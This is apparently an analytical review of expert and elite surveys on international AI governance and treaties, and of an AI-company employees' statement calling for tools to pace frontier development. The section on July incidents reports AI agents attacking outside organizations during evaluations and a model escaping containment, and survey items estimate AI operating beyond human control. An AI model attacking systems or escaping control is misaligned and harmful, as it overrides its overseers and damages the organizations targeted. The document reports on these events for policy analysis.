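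A score of 32 is a position between two extremes, not a 32% probability. Only the extremes had descriptions, so people could reasonably score the same outcome differently. For example, someone might expect that by 2035 the United States and China will have agreed on how to test the most capable models, that the EU will be enforcing its own law, and that India will have joined neither. That person could reasonably choose 30 or 60. The coherent extreme requires every major country to accept common rules and some way of enforcing them, so a low score is compatible with quite a lot of cooperation, including a treaty that one or two major countries refuse to join.

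Some of the pessimism probably has little to do with AI. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports an Atlantic Council survey of 447 geostrategists and foresight practitioners, conducted in November and December 2025. About half were American citizens, and roughly three-quarters were over 50. Sixty-three percent expected the world to be worse off in ten years, 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within the decade, and more than 40% expected another world war. Anyone with that outlook would presumably give international cooperation a low score on almost any subject.

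CFR's respondents were split on the number of actors, with 46% expecting frontier AI to stay concentrated and 54% expecting it to spread. Only 10% were undecided, scoring between 40 and 60 on the slider. CFR suggests that respondents may disagree about whether ever larger models will keep getting better, which would keep frontier AI expensive, or about what counts as spreading. It describes the 46% as foreseeing two or three actors and the 54% as foreseeing dozens. This simplifies a little too much, because those numbers describe the ends of the slider, while the two groups seem to include everyone on either side of the midpoint.

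The answers also varied widely by age. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% forecast concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those 65 or older. Across the two younger groups, 57% forecast concentration, so there was an overall majority for spreading only because so many respondents were 65 or older.

This disagreement matters for governance because an agreement among three actors is easier to negotiate and check than one among thirty. Respondents who gave the same low coherence score may have had different obstacles in mind, such as too many parties for any agreement to hold or two rivals that refuse to negotiate.

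### The treaty question

The policy section opens with the most specific treaty question in any of the surveys so far. Respondents rated how likely a multilateral treaty on frontier AI is to be in force by 2035, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The treaty would have to be legally binding and include "a verification or enforcement mechanism beyond voluntary reporting (analogous to the IAEA safeguards system)".

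Neither the text of CFR's results article nor its shorter summary article reports the answers. The coherence scores suggest that most respondents would have considered such a treaty unlikely, but they are a poor substitute because the two questions set different conditions. The slider's coherent end requires all major countries to take part. The treaty question doesn't, so a treaty among the EU, Canada and Brazil would count even if the United States and China stayed out. A respondent who expected that outcome could consistently answer "likely" to the treaty question and still give a low coherence score.

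The reference to the IAEA could also have affected the answers. While the survey was open, CFR hosted 33 participants from 19 institutes in its partner network, who took part in a simulated crisis involving frontier AI. CFR's *Council of Councils Fifteenth Annual Conference* (2026) reports that one of the two groups was skeptical about applying nuclear nonproliferation models to AGI and called for new, purpose-built institutions. People who held both views might have answered "unlikely" because they expected verification to take some other form, although the questionnaire gave the IAEA only as an analogy.

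### A conditional question about who leads

The next question begins with an assumption: "If a binding multilateral AI governance framework emerges by 2035", who is most likely to have driven it? Respondents could choose:

- the United States and close partners
- the European Union
- a US-China bilateral agreement
- a UN-led process
- a coalition of states in the Global South
- a private-sector initiative that states later adopt
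- some other actor

The largest group of respondents, though less than half, chose a US-China agreement. CFR doesn't give the percentage, but it reports that respondents also expected the EU to be an important driver.

Respondents were asked what would lead to a binding framework if one emerged, so the plurality for the US-China option isn't a forecast that the two countries will reach an agreement. A respondent might see a 10% chance of a binding framework by 2035 and a 50% chance that, if one does emerge, a US-China agreement will have led to it. She would choose the US-China option despite seeing only a 5% chance of a framework emerging that way. A colleague who puts the overall chance of a framework at 80% could choose the same option.

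The CFR result doesn't show that respondents prefer the US-China option. A former UN official might much prefer a UN process and still choose the US-China option because they think nothing binding will happen until the two strongest AI powers want it. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, machine learning researchers trusted the UN considerably more than the US or Chinese government. That doesn't conflict with the CFR result, because people can distrust both governments and still think only those governments can start the process.

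Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, call a US-China agreement "a dim prospect" that would leave most of the world on the sidelines. Both points are their own comments, and the second overlooks that the question was about a *multilateral* framework, which by definition has more than two members. Respondents who chose the US-China option were therefore describing an agreement between two countries that others later join or build on. The other countries might have little say in the terms, which is a reasonable complaint, but they would be members.

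### What an accident would change

Respondents separately rated how much each of seven events would shift their estimates if it happened within the next three years. They didn't pick the most important event or estimate how likely any of them was. Brandt and Segal, who work at CFR, also write that more than 70% of respondents "say a serious AI accident is the most likely trigger for change", which the survey didn't measure.

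The table below gives the figures in the text of CFR's results article. A dash means that the text has no figure.

| Event within three years | Effect on governance | Effect on who can build frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding international treaty or framework | Over 70%: more coherent | 43%: fewer actors |
| Serious AI accident or security incident | Over 70%: more coherent; 9%: minimal effect | Over 60%: fewer actors |
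| US-China military conflict or acute crisis | 53%: more fragmented | 53%: fewer actors |
| Large protests against AI | 44%: more coherent; 35%: minimal effect | 22%: fewer actors; 25%: more actors; 54%: minimal effect |
| Nationalization of a leading AI company | – | Over 60%: fewer actors |
| Open-source release that matches frontier models | – | Over 65%: more actors |
| Global South coalition with its own computing power | – | Over 65%: more actors |

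Most respondents to the CFR survey thought a serious accident, if one happened by 2029, would push countries toward common rules, though up to a fifth apparently expected it to push them apart. Brandt and Segal call an accident "the most likely trigger for change", but CFR gives the same figure, more than 70%, for an accident and for a treaty, so by their reasoning a treaty would be the most likely trigger too.

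The questionnaire described an accident "with international repercussions", but the results article describes it as having consequences for national security or public safety. That description could also fit an accident confined to one country. Respondents might have expected less international action after such an accident, since one government could respond to it alone.

Brandt and Segal conclude that things will get worse before they start to get better. Respondents may well believe that, but their answers don't imply it. Someone who thinks an accident would produce better rules could also think that an accident is unlikely, or that governments might agree on rules without one.

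Up to 30% of respondents didn't say that adopting a binding international treaty would make governance more coherent, even though it would seem to do so almost by definition. A few may already have expected coherent governance and so had no reason to raise their estimate. Others may have pictured a treaty that the main AI powers ignore, because the item doesn't specify who adopts it. If so, these respondents doubted both that a strong treaty would come about and that a treaty without those powers would change much.

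### Why pessimists may still want a treaty

Specialists' public statements show that their forecasts are a poor guide to what they want. Chris McGuire, a CFR fellow, led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and earlier worked on arms control with Russia. In CFR's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published on 24 September 2026, he calls a deal "extremely unlikely today" but argues that Washington can take steps now to make one more likely.

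A week earlier, Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, made a similar argument in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). She thought a formal agreement might be near impossible, but she wanted Presidents Trump and Xi to acknowledge, as a first step, that AI poses risks to both countries.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, is also pessimistic about an agreement, but he appears to oppose seeking one. According to the Associated Press, he said that it would be impossible to verify whether China kept any commitment on AI, and that the United States shouldn't "hand the whole ball game to China". All three could have chosen the same position on CFR's governance slider, even though they appear to differ on whether to seek an agreement.

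Some people who want a treaty may be pessimistic partly because they think policymakers don't want one. An expert who forecasts what governments will do has to guess what presidents and their advisers want, so CFR's low coherence scores partly reflect respondents' beliefs about other people's preferences. If the White House came to support an agreement, many respondents would presumably raise their scores without changing their own opinion of treaties.

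Some respondents may have had reasons to oppose even a verifiable treaty. Forty-three percent expected a treaty to leave frontier AI in fewer hands. CFR suggests they were thinking of Cold War arms control, which aimed to limit the number of nuclear powers. People worried about proliferation would count this as a benefit, but people in Brazil or India might see it as a way for two countries to keep the technology for themselves.

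CFR sometimes treats forecasts as opinions about policy. Its results article mentions a March 2026 survey in which 74% of Americans thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, then describes CFR's respondents as "similarly concerned" because only 5% believed that domestic institutions were keeping pace. The Americans were criticizing their government, which implies that they wanted more regulation, whereas CFR's respondents were forecasting how well institutions in different countries would have kept pace by 2035. The other 95% would include a libertarian who opposes regulation and expects regulators to fall behind.

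### The World Economic Forum's question

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) is based on a much larger elite survey of over 1,300 people in business, government, academia, international organizations and civil society, conducted between 12 August and 22 September 2025. Respondents rated the severity of 33 global risks. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over the next two years and 5th over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk.

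The Forum also asked which approaches respondents "expect to have the most potential for driving action on risk reduction and preparedness" over ten years. Respondents could choose up to three of nine options, including global treaties, "minilateral" treaties (those with only a few members), national and local regulation, corporate strategies, research and public education.

This design has advantages over the 2023 poll of computer science professors, who could pick only one regulator. Respondents to the Forum's survey could choose both national rules and a treaty, and the option for minilateral treaties would cover a US-China agreement.

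Still, "most potential" falls somewhere between CFR's forecasts and a question about what respondents want. A respondent who thinks a global treaty would work best but will never be signed could choose the treaty for what it might achieve or leave it out as unrealistic.

The Forum's overview chart, which covers all 33 risks, shows the answers as shares of responses, not of respondents. If every respondent chose three approaches for AI, global treaties could get at most a third of the responses, and a 20% share would mean that 60% of respondents chose them. The Forum's charts for single approaches, such as national and local regulation, use shares of respondents, so their figures can't be compared directly with those in the overview.

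According to the World Economic Forum, respondents answered this question only about the most severe risks. The answers on AI therefore probably come mainly from people who consider it a severe risk. These people may be more likely than other business and government leaders to see potential in a treaty.

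## How US national security practitioners weigh AI risk and regulation

Only about 12% of respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations survey worked for national governments. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts from 30 April to 15 July 2026, and 87% of them worked or had worked for the US government (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). IST asked them for forecasts and also asked which uses of AI should be off-limits and whether the United States should pursue arms control.

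### The respondents and the funder

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so this is a convenience sample. The response rate was 32%, counting only people who finished. The survey had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and IST offered each participant $150. Sixteen participants answered in an interview.

Respondents with government experience had served for a median of ten years. Of this group, 47% had worked at the Department of Defense, 36% at the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council. Former under secretaries and retired generals took part. The report doesn't distinguish serving officials from former ones, so it is unclear how many respondents can still act on their opinions.

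Ninety-three percent of respondents had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI's risks and opportunities as part of their job. The survey therefore mostly misses officials who rarely think about AI but still vote in meetings and sign off on budgets. In an appendix on limitations, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue. In the foreword, IST's chief executive and a retired Air Force general describe the sample size as "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased", but a larger sample from the same networks would have had the same bias.

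The appendix also lists some smaller problems. Every respondent saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favored options near the top. Interviewees may have given more socially acceptable answers than they would have in private. All respondents were based in the United States.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded the survey and partnered with IST on it. It also hosts the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A funder with a position can influence a survey through the choice of questions, and IST set out from the start to measure how much catastrophic risk officials would tolerate. But the questionnaire also had plenty of questions about AI's benefits, two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, and IST says its supporters don't determine its conclusions. There is no sign that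 the funding distorted the figures, but it is a reason to check the report's tables before relying on its headline claims.

### Red lines and missing norms

The table below lists the main results on governance. Percentages are shares of the people who answered each question, so "everyone" means up to 111 people. The sections on cybersecurity and nuclear weapons were optional.

| View | Share | Group |
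| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% | Everyone |
| AI should not control nuclear command systems autonomously | 89% | Everyone |
| AI should not start military actions that could escalate between states | 70% | Everyone |
| AI should not use lethal force without human authorization | 56% | Everyone |
| AI in mass surveillance should be a red line | 52% | Everyone |
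| Concerned about the lack of international norms for military AI | 66% | Everyone |
| The US should pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons | 61% | Everyone |
| International coordination is effective against catastrophic AI risk | 44% | Everyone |
| Some form of standard is the most effective way to regulate AI cyber risks | 93% | Cybersecurity section (42) |
| Arms control should include confidence-building measures on AI in nuclear systems | 72% | Nuclear section (42) |
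| Arms control should rely on informal norms alone | 26% | Nuclear section (42) |

The 96% support is nearly unanimous, but it is for a policy the US government already follows. According to the report's foreword, US policy has kept AI out of nuclear launch decisions. In July 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, which would have restricted the military more.

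Support for red lines dropped as they got closer to things militaries might want to do. Just over half of respondents would propose a red line against lethal force without human authorization. In 2019, 74% of the machine learning researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. This suggests that practitioners are more tolerant of such weapons than researchers are, though the questions were quite different.

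The red lines in this survey may also be domestic rather than international. Respondents chose the limits they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm, and a limit could be a Pentagon directive, an act of Congress or a treaty with China. Someone who wants the United States to keep humans in charge of its own missiles may have no interest in negotiating with other countries about it.

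More than a third of respondents gave the lack of international norms for military AI a 5, "extremely concerned", but nobody gave a 5 to any other diplomatic or geopolitical risk on the list. That is hard to believe, because the average scores ranged from 2.83 to 3.79, and in a group this size somebody nearly always picks the top of the scale. The questionnaire may not have offered a 5 for the other risks, or something may have gone wrong when IST processed the data. If scores for the lack of norms had been capped at 4, their average would have been below 3.5 instead of 3.79, and the lead over the other risks would have shrunk or disappeared.

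The finding that 66% were concerned about missing norms is safer to rely on, since that figure presumably combines scores of 4 and 5. It shows that most respondents saw a gap, but not whether they would fill it with a code of conduct, a joint declaration or a binding treaty.

### Support for arms control, doubts about coordination

The most direct question about international agreements was whether the United States should pursue arms control agreements specifically for AI-enabled weapons. Sixty-one percent said yes, 10% said no and 17% were uncertain. Another 14 people chose "other", most of them giving conditional support. Some doubted that anyone could design or enforce such an agreement, while others wanted non-binding norms first.

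A clear majority of respondents supported arms control of this kind, although outsiders might expect their profession to be hostile to it. But the question covers weapons, not the development of AI. Such an agreement would apply to a drone that picks its own targets, but probably not to the general-purpose model that wrote its software. Respondents could therefore favor it and still reject every provision of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The question also doesn't specify whether an agreement would be binding, who would join it, or whether inspectors would check compliance.

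The survey question closest to the issue of limits on general AI was about what developers should prioritize. Only 10% of respondents chose AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is what the leading companies are trying to build. Systems with only one of these properties got 28% each, and narrow systems with little autonomy got 22%. The 10% figure doesn't measure support for a halt, since someone can think a technology shouldn't be a priority without wanting governments to forbid it.

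Fewer respondents considered international coordination effective than any other way of reducing catastrophic AI risk. Forty-four percent did, compared with 79% for testing and evaluation, 74% for technical safeguards and 71% for operational governance. These percentages come from a summary box, while the detailed findings give 74% for testing and 69% for technical safeguards. The report doesn't explain the discrepancy, but leaving out people who answered "unsure" would produce one of about this size. If that is the cause, somewhat fewer than 44% of all respondents considered coordination effective.

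The 44% is consistent with the 61% support for arms control, because people can want an agreement they doubt will work. Also, one question was about weapons and the other was about catastrophic risk from AI in general.

In its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology describes the experts as skeptical that norms and other diplomatic measures can reduce risk, but eager for confidence-building measures. The 44% figure gives some support for the skepticism about diplomacy, but the evidence of skepticism about norms is weaker. In the nuclear section, 26% supported relying on informal norms *alone*, and someone who wanted norms along with something firmer would not have chosen that option.

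Confidence-building measures were the most popular approach, chosen by 72% of respondents, but the sample was small. The nuclear section had 42 respondents, and the percentages for this question only work out if 39 of them answered it, so 72% is 28 people. Respondents could choose several approaches, and 62% wanted red lines or prohibitions on particular uses, while 59% wanted to use AI to verify treaties. Only two people thought AI should stay out of arms control altogether. The Institute for Security and Technology gives sharing information about how AI fits into nuclear command systems as an example of a confidence-building measure. Confidence-building measures may have drawn the most support because measures like this one impose no limits.

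The written comments show more disagreement than the percentages do. IST used language models to help find themes in the comments, and staff then read the full text to check the results. Most respondents who wrote about opportunities wanted to prevent conflicts through earlier warning, international norms and red lines, but a vocal minority insisted that the real advantage lies in American primacy. One respondent wanted a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons, and some would move resources into arms control even if the United States ended up with less capable AI.

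### Speed, safety and the 93%

On the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development, 38% of respondents chose "balanced", 32% favored safety, and 29% favored speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as slightly skewed toward caution. The three-point gap is only three or four people, so stronger evidence for the skew is that 12% strongly prioritized safety and 2% strongly prioritized speed.

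Official policy at the time was much closer to the 2%. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Almost half of the respondents with government experience had worked at the Pentagon, but its leaders had already chosen a course that few respondents would have chosen. Knowing who was in charge would therefore have been more useful for predicting policy than surveying people with government experience.

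The survey's most quoted result on regulation comes from the cybersecurity section. According to the press release, 93% favored "mandatory regulations" to reduce cybersecurity risks from AI. The report has something weaker. IST asked for the most effective regulatory approach, and 39 of the 42 respondents chose one that involves some form of standard:

- 15 people (36%) chose federal baselines combined with rules for each sector
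- 13 people (31%) chose standards for each sector
- 11 people (26%) chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors

Only the last option is explicitly mandatory. The federal baselines and some sector standards might be mandatory too, but the answers don't show how many respondents assumed that. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported the three-way split and concluded that respondents disagreed about the right approach, which is a better summary than the press release's.

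The wording also made a high total likely, because respondents who rejected all three approaches seem to have had little else to choose except that no regulation would be effective. The report describes the 42 as mostly cybersecurity experts, but only 16% of all respondents, which would be about 18 people, named cybersecurity as a main area of expertise. All three approaches are domestic, so the 93% is not evidence of support for international rules.

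When all respondents were asked about gaps in US defenses against AI threats, 48% named legal and regulatory frameworks. Only the speed of the response was named more often, at 59%. In the comments, respondents complained that the government couldn't test AI systems itself and had to trust companies' claims. This would also be a problem for any international agreement, because a government that can't evaluate its own companies' models would struggle to verify what another country's models can do.

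### Who is above their own limit?

IST's headline result is that 61% of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. This figure combines answers to two questions. Respondents were asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and 26% put the probability at 10% or more. They were also asked for the highest risk of catastrophe worth running for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent set the limit below 1%, 26% set it at 5% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name one.

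Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. The result for each group was as follows:

| Estimated risk compared with own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |

The 61% is therefore 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. Depending on the other 55, the share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 31% (if none of them were at or above their limit) to 80% (if all of them were). The people who declined to name a limit may also differ from the rest, for instance because they consider such numbers meaningless.

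The majority also depends on counting the nine people who chose the same range for the risk and for their limit. Because the answers were ranges, someone who put the risk at 2% and their limit at 4% could have chosen "1% to under 5%" both times, even though their estimate was below their limit. Fewer than half of the 56 chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit.

The report omits these qualifications elsewhere. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in their discussion that most experts believe current risk exceeds their own threshold, and an appendix chart title makes a similar claim. Both are wrong, because 45% is not a majority and the question was about a catastrophe at any time before 2050 rather than current risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release gives the 61% figure without mentioning that half the sample is missing.

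Even if a solid majority put the risk above the limit they would accept, that would show little about which policies they prefer. The limit was the highest risk respondents would accept in exchange for American leadership in AI, but giving up leadership wouldn't necessarily remove the risk. An official could put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, consider anything above 1% unacceptable, and still want the United States to stay ahead because she thinks the risk would be 15% if China led. Another official with the same estimate and limit might want a treaty, and both would be counted in the 61%.

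### A median of 33%

IST also asked respondents for the probability that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The press release presented the median probability as a share of respondents ("33% expected that scenario to occur").

A median probability of 33% doesn't mean that 33% of respondents expected loss of control. If every respondent had answered 33%, the median would be the same, but nobody would have expected it to happen. In the published figures, at least a quarter of respondents gave a probability of 75% or more, and half gave 33% or less, so the share who thought loss of control more likely than not was between about a quarter and a half. The press release's figure falls in that range only by coincidence.

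Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes an even stronger version of this claim from the launch event, where Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the report's lead author, said respondents were "very confident" AI will operate outside human control within ten years. But at least half of her respondents, and perhaps most, thought it more likely that it wouldn't.

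Many respondents apparently thought that AI could permanently escape human control without killing 10 million people, unless they answered the questions about control and catastrophe inconsistently. The press release describes the control question as covering AI beyond human control with no way to regain it, which rules out a brief escape from a test environment. Yet most respondents put the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 much lower than 33%, commonly between 1% and 5%, and a majority put the risk of extinction below 1%.

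### Before the July incidents

Several cases of AI agents attacking outside organizations became public just after the survey closed on 15 July. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an attack on 16 July. OpenAI's agents had carried it out between 11 and 13 July, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during evaluations.

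These incidents became known after the survey closed, but they did not all happen after it closed, as Tkeshelashvili says in the press release. The Hugging Face attack took place in the survey's last week, and Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents at Anthropic went back to April. This makes little difference for interpreting the answers, since respondents could hardly react to incidents they hadn't heard about. They did know about Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced shortly before the survey opened.

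The report, published on 2 September, discusses the incidents alongside the survey results, so readers could easily mistake the answers for reactions to those incidents. For example, the 42 people in the cybersecurity section were judging a largely hypothetical event when asked whether operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended scope. Of these, 26% doubted that operators could or thought it might be impossible, 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built, and nobody was highly confident.

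The Council on Foreign Relations survey closed even earlier, on 16 June, so neither of these 2026 surveys shows what American policy elites think now that such incidents are public. Tkeshelashvili is sure that the incidents would have influenced the results, and they seem likely to have affected the estimates of loss of control. The effect on views about governance is harder to guess. Most of the incidents involved American companies, which the US government can regulate without other countries' agreement, but Wired reported in August that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had also escaped containment. That could persuade some officials that China has the same problem and might want to talk about it.

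IST calls the results a baseline, but neither the report nor the launch material mentions plans to repeat the survey. Surveying the same people again would be especially useful because it could show who changed their mind. With a new convenience sample, any difference in the results could reflect a change in opinion or just a change in respondents.

### Local officials and national legislators

Hatz and colleagues surveyed a less specialized group but had a better sample. They polled 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, drawn at random from the lists of CivicPulse, an organization that polls local governments. Support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74%. It rose in both parties, but mostly among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, compared with 75% to 84% among Democrats. The second wave came within six months of ChatGPT's release, so views in this group can evidently change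 fast.

The 74% shouldn't be compared with IST's 93%, because the first is agreement with a general statement and the second is a choice between forms of regulation. Respondents' uncertainty is a more informative comparison. Many local officials answered "don't know" to questions about AI's effect on conflict and war between great powers, which is unsurprising because they rarely deal with such matters. It is more striking that 27% of IST's respondents, who have made careers of these matters, were uncertain whether AI would raise or lower the risk of escalation between the United States and China, though 54% expected the risk to rise.

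Hatz and colleagues asked only about domestic policies and caution that their results don't generalize to state or federal policymakers. Both surveys largely lack members of Congress, who would have to approve any treaty or pass the laws to carry it out. In IST's sample, 17% of those with government experience had worked in or for Congress, but that category includes staff and support agencies as well as members.

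No published poll seems to have asked national legislators about international AI rules. The closest is Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), for which YouGov polled 108 members of the British House of Commons in May 2023. Forty-four percent felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. The published topics include jobs, fairness and whether existing British regulators are competent to govern AI, but not agreements with other countries.

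More recent evidence of what British legislators will support in public comes from ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. By May 2026, ControlAI reported that 125 parliamentarians from several parties had signed its statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. In ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a staff member recounts 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them directly with parliamentarians.

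Those 126 had agreed to meet a campaign group about the threat from AI, and the group then asked for their public support, so the number who signed can't be used to estimate opinion in Parliament. Signing also doesn't imply support for a treaty, since Parliament could regulate AI through a binding national law.

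## What is known of the views of AI company staff

A limited search found no survey with a stated method that asked staff of leading AI companies about international agreements. Broader studies included some staff but are poor substitutes. Twenty-five people from AGI companies answered the 2023 questionnaire by Schuett and colleagues, but it didn't mention treaties. The industry researchers in the UCL survey didn't necessarily work at leading companies.

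AIWI, a nonprofit that promotes employee protections in AI, runs an anonymous survey of AI company staff, but the search found no results from it on international agreements. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks and the best ways to address them, and predicts that their answers would conflict, with no clear majority. The paper also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose views their employees may not share, both said in early 2026 that they favored slower development but doubted whether an international agreement was feasible.

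### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The best available substitute for a survey is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of AI companies published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The statement's only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

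On the first day, 1,134 people signed the open letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* puts the count at 1,224 a day later, and the blogger Simon Willison gives a later figure of 1,324. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the first day's list, in which 533 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 included staff of Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* also mentions staff of the French company Mistral. Press coverage names no Chinese company, and Mowshowitz notes that xAI was conspicuously missing.

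Anthropic publicly supported the statement, which Amodei had signed. OpenAI was a little more guarded in its endorsement, saying that the world might someday need to pace AI progress and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement is therefore partly a company position, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic.

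### Tools or a slowdown?

Some headlines misstated the request. Gold (2026) wrote in CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that senior staff had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor is titled *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026), although its machine-written summary describes the request correctly.

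The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, but did not ask for a slowdown now. Someone who wants companies to go at full speed for the next two years could sign, provided they want companies to be able to slow down after that. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and reported that "they don't want a pause".

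Wildeford's description doesn't fit everyone either. The site had 70 public comments on the first day, and their authors disagreed about how urgent a slowdown was:

- David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.
- Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.
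- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not consider the current pace dangerous yet.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis.

Signatories also disagreed about who should act. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, while Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Dean Ball of OpenAI, writing elsewhere, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. The statement doesn't mention a treaty, an agency or inspections, so all of them could sign it. Only about 6% of signatories had commented by the end of the first day, so the comments show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

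### Objections and replies

Mowshowitz mentions critics who dismissed the effort as profit-seeking by the companies, and others who saw any groundwork for international cooperation as a step toward tyranny. One version of the concern about profit is regulatory capture, in which leading companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. OpenAI helped with the wording, which gives critics some reason to worry.

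Several signatories had similar concerns. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture and was wary of how governments might use AI. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would leave control of AI in a few hands, and that starting early would give people time to design something better. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced systems into private use by a few people. These replies give good reasons to start early but don't explain how to keep the largest companies from writing the rules in their own favor.

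The other main objection is that a slowdown would help China. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing their lead if they slow down alone. The statement was written with this objection in mind and calls for an international effort because nobody wants to slow down first. Dylan Moore of OpenAI signed while insisting that the United States keep its lead, and that any slowdown be enforceable and give no advantage to countries that stay out. Michael Thiessen of Google pointed out that China had shown interest in cooperating on safety.

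The tools the signatories want to develop presumably include methods of verification. A critic's objection that nobody could verify China's compliance is therefore a reason to do the research, unless the critic thinks the research is bound to fail.

Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the statement was too weak. He called it "softpedaling" and would have preferred it to say that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agreed on the substance but thought many fewer people would have signed if it had said "stop". If he is right, the number of signatures depends on the wording as well as on what staff believe. Fewer of the same staff would probably have signed a call for a halt, and more would probably have signed a call for further dialogue.

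### What the number of signatures shows

The signatures show that at least 1,134 people at AI companies were willing to endorse this text, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, two competing companies. This is good evidence that concern about the pace of automated research extends well beyond a few dissidents.

Estimating the share of staff who signed requires company headcounts. Mowshowitz quotes figures that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn on the day of publication. The table combines them with the signatory counts in akrolsmir's copy.

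| Company | Signatories on the first day | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google / DeepMind | 191 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,054 | 26,259 | 4.0% |

Trask searched the website's text and found slightly more signatories, but his total was also about 4%. Even if all 1,324 people in the later count had worked at these three companies, the share would be only about 5%.

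The figures for Google are the least reliable. The signatories came from all over the company, including its cloud business, while the headcount appears to cover only DeepMind, so the true share is lower for both DeepMind and Google as a whole. The totals also include recruiters and sales staff, a few of whom signed. The share among researchers may well be higher. Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed, but he gives no figure for researchers alone.

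Some of the other 96% oppose the request, but nobody knows how many. Not signing reveals no more about a person's views than not answering the UCL team's email did. The statement had no option for "no", and these figures date from its first day, when many employees may not have seen it. Some people never sign open letters, some fear the consequences, and some presumably agree with Soares that the text is too weak.

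Differences between companies are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's share is about five times Google's. Its staff may be more worried, but signing was probably also easier there because the company had endorsed the statement and several of its founders had signed it. Google had not responded to CNN's request for comment when the news came out.

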